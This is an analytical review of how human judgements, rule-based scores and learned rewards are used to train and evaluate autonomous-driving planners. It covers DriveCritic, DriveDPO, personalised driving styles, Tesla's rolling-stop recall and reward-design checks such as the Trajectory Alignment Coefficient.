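In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for scenes in which human drivers scored poorly on lane keeping or progress. They paired each human trajectory with an alternative from a large fixed list, which gave 5,730 pairs.

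In the first kind of pair, one trajectory leaves the lane centre, and the other stays close to it but makes at least 20 percentage points less progress. Given the weights, a lane-keeping fault lowers the score as much as losing 40 percentage points of progress. If the human moves over for a lorry and makes 95% progress while the alternative stays in lane and makes 70%, the human scores 0.86 and the alternative 0.91. In the second kind, the trajectories differ only in progress, and the human is always the slower one.

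The paper's main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs, choosing the human trajectory in 608 of the 663 lane-keeping conflicts (91.7%) and 304 of the 503 progress-only pairs (60.4%).

Song and colleagues deliberately included mirror pairs, in which the human driver stays in lane and the alternative leaves it to go faster. The annotator mostly chose the human driver there too, so the 91.7% doesn't mean that people care more about progress than about lane keeping. This fits the idea that drivers adapt to context the rules can't represent. But the alternatives may also have looked slightly wrong for the road, because they came from a fixed list and nobody had driven them in that scene.

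The NAVSIM score ranked the chosen trajectory higher in only 41.4% of the test pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. This is partly because of how the researchers picked the pairs. When only progress differs, the faster trajectory always scores higher, so the score disagreed with the annotator in all 304 of these pairs where the annotator chose the slower one. Song and colleagues also seem to have computed the score without the human filter, since they report an average lane-keeping score of 0.87 for human drivers on the test recordings, and the filter would have raised this to 1. With the filter on, a human who moved over for the lorry would lose no points for doing so and would score higher on progress, but the results for the progress-only pairs would not change.

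### Training a judge

Song and colleagues then trained a vision-language model with seven billion parameters to choose between the trajectories. The model receives three camera views, an overhead map for each trajectory, the car's speed and acceleration, and the progress and lane-keeping scores.

No person labelled the 4,564 training pairs. For lane-keeping conflicts, the researchers always marked the human trajectory as preferred. GPT-5 labelled the progress-only pairs, following instructions condensed from the annotator's guideline. It matched the annotator 82% of the time on the test set. If both methods work as well on the training pairs as on the test pairs, roughly one training label in eight is wrong.

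The model first learned to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, which was given the preferred answer for each of 1,100 pairs and wrote out reasoning that led to it. The model was then trained on the training pairs by reinforcement learning, with rewards for matching the label and for using the right answer format.

| Judge | Accuracy on the 1,166 test pairs |
|---|---|
| NAVSIM score | 41.4% |
| The vision-language model before training | 48.0% |
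| GPT-5 with the judge's ordinary prompt | 55.2% |
| The model after imitating GPT-5's reasoning | 64.5% |
| A conventional image classifier | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic, after both stages | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the human trajectory | 78.2% |

The last row follows from the label counts. DriveCritic learned something, but it did no better than a rule that needs no understanding of the scene. However, DriveCritic was not told which trajectory was the human one, and a judge that doesn't need a recorded human path could score plans in new situations.

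The model's choice also depends on the order of the two trajectories. When Song and colleagues swapped them, the model kept its choice in only 81.8% of pairs. In the rest, it was right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on the consistent pairs works out at about 82%. Developers could query the model in both orders and send inconsistent cases to a person.

### How accurate could a judge be?

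The 60 to 40 split in *DriveCritic* is between scenes, as the annotator preferred the slower human trajectory in some and the faster one in others. If every choice had a clear reason, a judge could in principle predict them all. Accuracy would be limited to 60% only if people split 60 to 40 on each pair, because then even always predicting the majority choice would get 40% of individual answers wrong.

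Telling these possibilities apart requires several annotators for each pair. Song and colleagues had only one, who discarded pairs that seemed too ambiguous, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure agreement between annotators. GPT-5's 82% suggests that the labels follow the written guideline fairly consistently, but not that other drivers would write the same guideline.

The raters in *CHOP*, who compared paths for walking robots, agreed 79.3% of the time. If each rater independently gives the majority answer with the same probability, that probability is about 88%, since 0.88² + 0.12² is roughly 0.79. A similar figure for driving would leave DriveCritic some room to improve, but the tasks differ enough that this is only a rough guide. Song and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair, so its accuracy on the progress-only pairs, where there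 is more to learn, is unclear.

When Sun and colleagues tested DriveJudge on the same data, they tried to remove the ambiguity by dropping 304 pairs in which the trajectories seemed about equally good, such as creeping forward and standing still. On the remaining 862 pairs, DriveJudge chose correctly 82.8% of the time and DriveCritic 76.3%.

The remaining pairs are probably not a fair sample. Choosing the trajectory closer to the human path matched the annotator's choice 70.5% of the time. One trajectory in every pair is the human path, so the annotator chose it in 608 of the 862 pairs. In the full set the annotator chose it in 912 pairs, so the annotator must have chosen it in all 304 dropped pairs. The full set has exactly 304 progress-only pairs in which the annotator chose the human path. If Sun and colleagues dropped those pairs, the annotator chose the faster trajectory in every remaining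 progress-only pair, and a judge can do well by learning to favour speed. Choosing the human path in lane-keeping conflicts and the faster trajectory elsewhere would be right 93.6% of the time.

### Rejecting plans that only look human

Imitating human paths also has a weakness, because a plan's distance from the human path doesn't show whether the plan is safe. Suppose the car in front brakes hard and the human driver stops 2 m behind it. A plan that stops 3 m further on ends in a crash, and one that stops 3 m earlier is harmless, but both are equally far from the human path. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the original NAVSIM score to tell such plans apart.

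Their model chooses among 8,192 trajectories, which the researchers obtained by clustering recorded human driving. In the first stage, it learns to give each trajectory a probability that depends on both its score and its distance $d$ from the human path. With the paper's settings, the target simplifies to

$$p \propto \text{score} \times e^{-0.1\,d}$$

A plan at distance 1 with a safety score of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.18, while a plan at distance 5 with a score of 0.9 gets 0.55, so the safer plan is about three times as likely. A plan with a score of 0 gets zero probability, even if it closely resembles human driving.

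The second stage uses direct preference optimisation. The model samples 1,024 trajectories, and the one with the highest target probability becomes the preferred option. The rejected option is the trajectory closest to the human path among those that score below 0.3. This concentrates training on the low-scoring plans that pure imitation would be most likely to choose.

| Training signal | Avoids causing collisions | Stays on the road | Progress | NAVSIM score |
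|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human driving | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| NAVSIM score | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then preference pairs | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

The second row shows that the model that learned only from the score caused more collisions than the one that only imitated people, even though a collision is a veto in that score. Human driving evidently contains information about safety that the model did not learn from the score alone.

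The evidence for the preference pairs is weaker. They added 1.2 points, of which 0.7 came from how the rejected plan was chosen. When the *NAVSIM* researchers trained another model three times with different random starts, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.56, so gains of this size could partly be luck. DriveDPO was also trained on the same score used to test it. In a separate closed-loop simulation, it successfully completed 30.62% of 220 routes, about one route more than the best earlier system in the comparison (30.00%). Shang and colleagues didn't run that test without the preference pairs. They concede that a fixed weighted score can't capture every risk.

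*DriveCritic* and *DriveDPO* conflict less than they seem to. A plan with no veto and a safe time to collision scores at least 0.42, so every plan that DriveDPO rejects has a safety fault. The DriveCritic pairs have no such faults, because both trajectories in each pair score perfectly on everything except lane keeping and progress. One could therefore consistently trust the rules to judge crashes and a person to judge how far to move over for a lorry.

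### Hazards that a person missed

That division of labour assumes people are reliable about what they see. Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, compared one annotator with a program that labels camera frames as safe or unsafe. The program divides the image into classes such as road and pedestrian, then adds up three risks: a pedestrian on the road, a zebra crossing partly hidden by traffic, and a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view. If the total is high enough, the reward stops favouring speed and penalises driving fast towards a pedestrian.

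The researchers applied it to 1,315 frames of real driving in which pedestrians cross. The annotator marked a frame unsafe if the car should give way or be cautious.

| | Program: unsafe | Program: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator: unsafe | 92 | 226 |
| Annotator: safe | 235 | 762 |

The program flagged one frame that the annotator had called safe, in which a pedestrian almost entirely hidden behind a road sign was crossing. In another frame, the program missed a pedestrian in plain view, possibly because the pixels at the pedestrian's feet included road markings as well as road.

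The first example shows that people can miss hazards, but the counts don't show that the program is good at finding them. It flagged 28.9% of the frames the annotator called unsafe and 23.6% of those the annotator called safe. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only about 0.05. Calling every frame safe would have matched the annotator more often than the program did. Some of the 235 frames that only the program flagged contain real hazards, but Asodia and colleagues don't report how many, though a second annotator could have checked them in an afternoon. The researchers call the comparison inconclusive and recommend more annotators with varied driving experience.

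The labels were more useful in simulation. Asodia and colleagues used them to train a braking policy with implicit Q-learning, the method HALO used, and tested it at a crossing partly or fully hidden by a parked vehicle. The policy succeeded in 91 to 100 of 100 runs, depending on the traffic and how much of the crossing was hidden. With rewards from a vision-language model, the range was 77 to 99. This suggests that a simple rule can provide a better training signal than a general-purpose model, at least in the one situation it was designed for. In VL-DPO, Xu and colleagues used their vision-language model for an easier task, choosing among trajectories instead of scoring every frame.

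### Overruling a safety rule

DriveJudge combines rules and human judgement more closely than DriveCritic does. A vision-language model selects which of seven NAVSIM rules apply to a scene, and ordinary code calculates the score from them. For a car moving round roadworks, for example, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule but keep the collision check. On 1,083 test clips, DriveJudge ranked a reasonable clip above a faulty one 78.9% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the NAVSIM score. The same kind of model reached only 68.7% when trained to give a score directly, which is good evidence that it helps to have the model select the rules and code calculate the score.

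The weak point is how the model learns when to switch a rule off. If an annotator called a clip reasonable but it scored low on a rule, that rule is labelled irrelevant in training. This makes sense for lane keeping, but the procedure makes no exception for collisions or time to collision, even though the model's written instructions describe both as always critical. If an annotator overlooked a pedestrian behind a road sign and called the clip reasonable despite a low time-to-collision score, the model would learn to ignore the time-to-collision rule.

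Many of these conflicts are probably false alarms, since real collisions are rare in recorded driving and an object's measured position can be slightly off. Even so, developers could let a single annotator override the rules on lane keeping, progress and comfort, but require a second check before anyone overrides a rule about crashes. The NAVSIM filter carries a similar risk of excusing unsafe driving at traffic lights. Human drivers average 0.97 on the red-light rule in the test recordings. In scenes where the human driver fails it, the filter excuses every plan that runs the light, whether the driver really ran it or the data is wrong.

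## Personal driving styles and traffic law

The NAVSIM filter excuses a broken rule in a single scene if the human driver broke it there too. A car that learns its owner's style goes further by using that person's habits as the standard for every trip. Researchers working on personalised driving have often assumed that owners want this, so a driver who follows other cars closely would get a car that does the same.

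### Riding with your own driving

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption with 15 students. Their simulator was a classroom projection screen with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant first drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway. In a later session, they sat as passengers while the car performed some of these tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own.

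Participants did not know that one of the four driving styles was their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out wobbles in the steering because people in a pilot had recognised their own clumsy braking. Participants rated each style for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving and how much they would want it for everyday use.

The researchers compared styles using a defensiveness score, which averages measures such as speed in turns and distance to the car in front. The average participant scores about zero. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and the preferred styles were more defensive on average (p = 0.012). The test statistic implies a modest average gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The calculation treats about 60 choices as independent although only 15 people made them, so the evidence is weaker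 than the p-value suggests.

The gap was clear in only two of the four test tasks: a lane change with another car approaching fast and a left turn at traffic lights. In a third task, participants on average chose a style more aggressive than their own. But even the "defensive" car in that task scored −0.22, so people who wanted a cautious car had few to choose from.

Participants were also poor at recognising their own driving style. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% failed to identify it, compared with the 75% expected from guessing among four styles. One participant, shown their own driving, complained that the car had left more room than they would have. Yet 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive. But people may instead assume that whichever style they like is their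 own. Participants gave both ratings in the same interview, so the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

The simulator didn't move, which makes hard braking and sharp turns feel harmless, and 12 of the participants were between 18 and 24. Repeating the study in a real car with a wider range of people would be very useful. Survey answers only partly agree with the study. When 352 people answered the same questions about their own driving and about how a self-driving car should drive, most wanted the car to drive less aggressively than they believed they did. The simulator participants, by contrast, mostly chose what they believed was their own style.

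Recordings of an owner's driving may not reliably show how the owner wants to be driven. Inverse reinforcement learning would recover the wrong preference from them, even if it modelled the owner's driving accurately. Ratings that the owner gives as a passenger avoid this problem but take more of the owner's time.

### Profiles and instructions in Drive My Way

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that adapts to a driver's habits and to their wishes on a particular trip. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. Each then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. The scenarios included parked vehicles blocking the lane and pedestrians stepping out from behind them.

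One network turns the questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a short stretch of driving. Training brings each driver's two lists together and pushes apart lists from different drivers. The loss for driver $m$ is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(p_m,\,b_m)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,\text{sim}(p_j,\,b_m)/\tau}}$$

where $b_m$ is the list for the driving, $p_j$ is the list for driver $j$'s questionnaire, sim measures how alike two lists are, and $\tau$ controls how much small differences matter. Suppose there are three drivers, the similarities are 0.9 for the right questionnaire and 0.5 and 0.1 for the others, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The right questionnaire then gets a probability of 61%, and the loss is 0.50.

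After this step, the system can estimate how someone drives from the questionnaire alone. The driving model takes the questionnaire's list as an input, along with the camera image, the route and any instruction. It first plans an ordinary manoeuvre, then slightly adjusts the speed and steering.

The researchers train these changes with group relative policy optimisation, the method used to train Poutine with Waymo's ratings. Here, however, the reward is similarity to what the driver did in the recording, a target that Basu and colleagues question.

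To make the model use the questionnaire answers, the researchers also train it on each recording with the profile of the most dissimilar driver, scaling the recorded action to estimate what that driver would have done. The printed formula scales in the wrong direction. If a brisk driver uses twice as much throttle as a gentle one, the target for the gentle profile is double the brisk driver's throttle instead of half. This is presumably a slip in the paper, since the finished model drives more slowly for cautious drivers.

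### Safety as one term among three

Instructions such as "I'm late for work" work through a second reward:

$$R = w_s R_{\text{safety}} + w_e R_{\text{efficiency}} + w_c R_{\text{comfort}}$$

The safety term is 1 if the time to collision is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The efficiency term is highest at a preferred speed, and the comfort term is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. GPT-5 reads the instruction and the scenario and proposes the weights, the thresholds and the preferred speed. Experts review these proposals, which must stay within preset upper bounds for each style.

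The safety threshold depends on the instruction, so a gap that counts as unsafe for a cautious passenger can count as safe for one in a hurry. Failing to meet the threshold also doesn't override the other terms, as a collision does in the NAVSIM score. One version of the model uses fixed weights of 0.35 for safety, 0.35 for efficiency and 0.30 for comfort. If the car passes a parked lorry smoothly at its preferred speed but below the safety threshold, it scores 0.65 at that moment. If it waits behind the lorry, it gets the safety and comfort points but almost nothing for efficiency, which also totals about 0.65. Any shift of weight from safety to efficiency would then give passing the higher score.

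The table compares this fixed version with the full method, whose weights change with the instruction, and with SimLingo, the driving model that Wang and colleagues started from. All runs were in closed-loop simulation and ended at the first collision.

| Model | Instruction | Success rate | Average speed | Distance to car in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Aggressive | 65.8% | 7.66 m/s | 26.0 m |
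| SimLingo | Conservative | 65.6% | 7.21 m/s | 29.1 m |
| Fixed weights | Aggressive | 71.0% | 7.86 m/s | 26.5 m |
| Fixed weights | Conservative | 71.1% | 7.75 m/s | 26.9 m |
| Full method | Aggressive | 67.4% | 7.72 m/s | 26.4 m |
| Full method | Conservative | 71.6% | 6.18 m/s | 30.1 m |

The full method responds much more strongly to instructions than the fixed version, but its success rate is 4.2 percentage points lower when the passenger asks for aggressive driving. The fixed version shows no such drop, even though its safety threshold also varies with the instruction. This suggests that the shift in weights reduces safety somewhat, although the paper gives no margins of error and the difference could be partly due to chance.

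The effects of driving habits and instructions can also add up. In emergency-braking scenes, an aggressive instruction lowered the driving score by one or two points for three of the four drivers that the paper examines most closely. For the fourth, who was already the fastest, the score fell from 95.1 to 84.0.

### Recognisable driving and welcome driving

For the test of long-term habits, Wang and colleagues trained the model on 25 of the drivers and held out five. They sorted all the drivers into clusters by their recorded driving, then had the model drive 12 test routes with a given driver's profile. Their measure of success, the Alignment Score, is how often a classifier put the model's driving in that driver's cluster.

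The score was 11 out of 12 for each of two known drivers and 10 out of 12 for each of two new ones. This is encouraging, since the model had only a questionnaire for the new drivers. A supplement lists ten drivers, with 102 correct classifications out of 120, but the paper identifies only two of them as new. The paper also doesn't give the number of clusters. Guessing would be right about half the time with two clusters and about a fifth of the time with five.

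The score would stay the same if the model swapped two drivers within a cluster, so it measures agreement with a type of driver, such as one of PATH-Net's three operator groups. It also measures how closely the model imitates drivers, not whether they would approve of the result. A model that tailgates because the driver does gets a perfect score, even if the driver would hate it as a passenger.

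Ten evaluators also compared each driver's recordings with the model's driving and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. The average ratings for the four drivers ranged from 7.8 to 8.7. The paper doesn't report whether the drivers themselves would want to be driven this way. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by repeating Basu and colleagues' procedure with the same 30 people.

In a smaller study of instructions, five evaluators watched clips of conservative, neutral and aggressive driving and rated how well each clip followed its instruction, how smooth the driving was and how safe it seemed. They rated Drive My Way above two other models in all 60 comparisons. But two of the evaluators rated Drive My Way's conservative clips higher than its aggressive ones in all four types of scenario, and the other three did the reverse. Since everyone rated the same styles, the ratings probably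 reflect the evaluators' differing preferences as well as how well the model followed instructions.

### Setting the style with weights

A passenger could also choose a style directly, with no questionnaire or recording. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a single network that accepts four weights $\lambda$, which add up to 1. In effect, it learns to maximise

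$$r_{\text{core}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{aggressiveness}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{comfort}} + \lambda_3 r_{\text{speed}} + \lambda_4 r_{\text{efficiency}}$$

The core reward encourages progress and penalises collisions, leaving the road, crossing lane boundaries and speeding. The passenger can't change it. Training sets the weights on the other reward terms at random for each trip, so the network learns to drive at any setting and the passenger can change those weights without retraining.

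This keeps safety more separate from style than Drive My Way does. Raising the speed weight doesn't reward speeding, for instance, because the target speed comes from the speed limit. However, the core reward is only one part of a sum, so a large enough style reward could in principle outweigh a penalty.

The weights worked as intended, with more weight on speed raising the average speed and more weight on comfort reducing jerk. At one junction, sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 m/s² with all the weight on aggressiveness, compared with 0.9 m/s² with all of it on comfort. But the aggressiveness term rewards the car for accelerating and turning sharply, regardless of any benefit. A person who drives aggressively is usually trying to arrive sooner, and might be annoyed by a car that corners sharply without saving time.

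No people took part in the tests. The researchers report a "preference alignment" of 11.3 degrees, which is the angle between the chosen weights and the network's estimates of future reward. This shows that the weights influence the network, but not that any passenger would recognise the driving as comfortable or sporty. The car was also weak at basic driving, completing an average of 57% of its route, and the researchers left traffic lights out of the task.

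For comparison, Wang and colleagues applied this method using weights they worked out from each driver's recordings. It put only 3 to 7 of the 12 routes in the right cluster. However, Surmann and colleagues designed the weights for people to set themselves, which avoids inferring preferences from their driving.

### A rolling stop as a setting

A style setting can conflict with the law even if engineers write it by hand. In October 2020, Tesla gave some users of its Full Self-Driving Beta software a "rolling stop" function, which let the car go through certain junctions without stopping fully. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists the conditions:

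- The driver had enabled the function in the profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility was good enough.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car was supposed to stop completely. According to The Drive, both the "Average" profile and the boldest one, "Assertive", allowed rolling stops.

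Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles. A free over-the-air software update disabled the rolling-stop function. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022). In the recall report, however, the safety problem is an increased risk of collision. Most US states also require a full stop at stop signs.

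The rolling-stop case shows that a common human habit can be unlawful, and that a regulator may object even when the software restricts the habit to quiet junctions. It provides no evidence that learning from human preferences makes cars break the law, because the rolling stop was a programmed option. A model trained on recordings of people who roll through stop signs could pick up the habit, which would be harder to find and switch off because nobody would have written down the conditions for it. Ratings might not remove the habit, because Waymo's rubric deducts two points for a broken traffic rule and an otherwise faultless rolling stop could still score 8 out of 10.

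### Later inquiries into Tesla

In February 2023, Tesla recalled all vehicles with its Full Self-Driving Beta software, nearly 363,000 in total. Fortune (2023) reported that the reasons included cars driving straight on from turn-only lanes, not stopping completely and not reliably obeying speed limits.

NHTSA opened a broader inquiry in October 2025, covering an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. In most reports, the car ran a red light or entered a lane for oncoming traffic. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Drivers must supervise the software and remain responsible for obeying the law, so the inquiry focuses on whether they have enough time to step in when the car does something unexpected.

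By December 2025, complaints had risen from 44 to 62, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The regulator asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation and showing what the system detected, what it planned and what the driver did. The regulator could use these records to tell whether a car misread a red light or read it correctly and went anyway. Only the second case would suggest a problem with the system's priorities, whether engineers wrote them or the system learned them from people.

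In January 2026, Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 February to answer some of the questions. The inquiry was still open in March, when Electrek reported that the regulator had stepped up a separate Tesla investigation into driving in poor visibility. In October 2026, the regulator began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four reported incidents and no crashes. Assessing the petition doesn't mean that the regulator accepts the allegation.

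### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and leaves the details to a statement of safety principles. The Act also requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel legally, which it defines as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. Neither test depends on the owner's habits. A personalised car could still brake more gently or wait longer for a gap than other cars, but its owner's driving style wouldn't justify a dangerous pass.

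The phrase "careful and competent driver" is hard to turn into a test, because someone has to work out what such a driver would have done in a particular emergency. Waymo (2026) proposes a computer model for this, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, estimates when an unimpaired driver who is watching the road would react. ReD also simulates what the driver does next.

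ReD is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats behaviour as an effort to keep surprise low. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry when the simulated driver expected a clear lane, surprise builds up as the pedestrian keeps coming. The driver revises its beliefs about where the pedestrian is going, then brakes, swerves or does both. ReD can also slow down beforehand because someone might be behind the lorry. Developers can use ReD as a benchmark by putting it and the automated car into the same simulated conflict and comparing the outcomes.

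ReD needs no human annotations, unlike Waymo's 0-to-10 ratings, so Waymo expects it to handle thousands of scenarios. But a model of how people behave doesn't determine how they ought to behave. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) presents a model intended to reproduce human reactions in three different scenarios, including how likely people are to crash. Someone still has to decide how alert and cautious the reference driver should be. Waymo is working with regulators and standards bodies on this and has released research code for non-commercial use. This is helpful because a company that tests its own cars has an interest in an easy benchmark.

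Waymo's announcement doesn't report how often its cars do better than ReD, or how large a shortfall would count as a failure. The benchmark also covers only collision avoidance. A car that rolls through an empty junction at 5 mph has no collision to avoid, so comparing it with ReD's evasive manoeuvres wouldn't reveal the offence.

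## Testing a learned reward against human rankings

Engineers can test a car against a reference driver such as Waymo's ReD only once the car can drive. They can examine a learned reward before any vehicle acts on it, by calculating the total reward it gives to each of a few trajectories that people find easy to rank.

### Crashing compared with staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on cars that learn by trial and error, and studied ten of the hand-written rewards closely. One of their checks compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. The researchers could calculate both totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven gave the crash the higher total. (One of the seven came from a racing game, where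 crashing matters less.)

One of the seven reward functions gives a car travelling at 5 m/s about 5 points every tenth of a second and deducts 10 for a collision, so a crash cancels only about 0.2 seconds of driving. On a 125 m route, crashing halfway scores 601.5, while staying parked scores −50.

For the two rewards that passed, the researchers worked out how much crash risk each would accept. One was for crossing a junction. It deducts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A clean crossing scores 0.8, waiting until time runs out scores −1, and crashing halfway scores −10.1. If $q$ is the chance of a crash, crossing and waiting are equally good when

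$$0.8(1-q) - 10.1q = -1$$

which gives $q = 0.165$. A car that maximises this reward should cross whenever the risk of a crash is below 16.5%.

Under this reward, a collision every 0.11 km is acceptable, and under the other, one every 1.02 km is. Even under the stricter reward, an acceptable car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimate drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 do. These distances somewhat overstate the problem, because the two tasks were only about 20 m and 40 m long and a normal trip includes long stretches without a junction, but crashing at one junction in six is still unacceptable.

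If a car still drives badly, a heavy penalty may teach it never to move, so designers have a reason to keep penalties mild. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

The same calculation is useful for newer scores. The original NAVSIM scores for the parked lorry are 0.96 for a good pass, 0.58 for waiting and 0 for a collision, so a planner that maximises its average score should attempt the pass even if the chance of a collision is nearly 40%. This matters most when developers train on the score, as in *DriveDPO*.

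Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded habits, such as staying near the lane centre, as well as outcomes. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that reward design received too little attention. Learning the reward from people avoids some of this guesswork, but Knox and colleagues point out that nobody can fully check a learned reward without already knowing the right one. They recommend their checks as a partial test.

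### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A single comparison can expose a bad reward but doesn't measure how good a reasonable one is. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. It is based on Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing rankings:

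$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Suppose a rater ranks four ways of dealing with the parked lorry, which gives six pairs to compare. The table lists the four ways from best to worst, with the total each one gets under three possible rewards.

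| Trajectory | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, smooth pass | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Pass with a late swerve | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Needless stop behind the lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision with the lorry | 2 | −50 | 0 |
| Coefficient | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Rewards A and B each order five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so both have a coefficient of (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Reward B only swaps two passes that end safely. Reward A ranks a collision above a needless stop, so a car trained on it might hit the lorry to avoid waiting. Reward C ranks the collision and the stop equally, which is hardly better than reversing them, but its coefficient is 0.91 because a tie lowers the coefficient less than a reversal does.

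The researchers' driving example has the same problem. A successful drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50, so a drive with a 10% chance of crashing scores 4 on average. The reward therefore ranks the risky drive above staying parked, although most people would not. The coefficient is again 0.67.

A longer list of trajectories makes such an error even harder to see. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, and a reward that misorders only the collision pair would have a coefficient of 0.97. Developers could avoid this by separately reporting the pairs that involve a collision and rejecting any reward that misorders one.

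If there are no ties, the coefficient is one minus twice the human disagreement rate, which W-RIZZ uses for terrain. On this scale, the reward in *CHOP* would score 0.66 on held-out comparisons, and the agreement between its human raters would score 0.59. A coefficient well below 1 can therefore partly reflect disagreement between people.

The result also depends on which trajectories people rank. If every example shows calm motorway driving, the coefficient can't show how the reward scores driving near pedestrians. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using trajectories that differ clearly in behaviour. In their small test world, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200, but driving on roads involves many more kinds of situation.

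### Tuning a reward with the coefficient

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for an agent looking for food and water on a four-by-four grid. They picked the reward that led to better behaviour 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the coefficients. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficients came from the task's own score, so the study shows that the coefficients are useful when the ranking is right.

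*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, January 2026) describes a harder task, in which another 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs with the preferred clip marked. All 11 could see the total their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

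The researchers then trained landing agents on each participant's final reward. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The 20% comes almost entirely from one person, since the reported standard error of 20 points is only possible if one of the five did nearly perfectly and the other four hardly ever succeeded. The result suggests that the coefficient helps, but the p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. Tuning was still slow, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

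### Learning a reward from the coefficient

The researchers therefore turned the coefficient into a training target called Soft-TAC. A count of correct pairs doesn't change when a weight moves slightly, so training can't use it directly. Soft-TAC replaces it with a smooth curve:

$$L = 1 - \text{average of } y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the total rewards of the two trajectories, $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the curve rises.

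Soft-TAC differs from the usual Bradley-Terry training mainly in how it treats large errors. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the reward puts the wrong trajectory ahead by 0.5. The usual loss corrects the gap with a strength of 0.62, and Soft-TAC with 0.79. If the wrong trajectory is ahead by 3, the strengths are 0.95 and 0.01, so Soft-TAC barely corrects the larger error.

When the reward strongly disagrees with a human label, training with Soft-TAC barely corrects it. This is sensible if the rater clicked the wrong button, but dangerous if the reward scores a collision far above a needless stop, which is the most serious error. The researchers prove that Soft-TAC tolerates wrong labels, but only in the limit as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, and only if some available reward fits all the correct labels.

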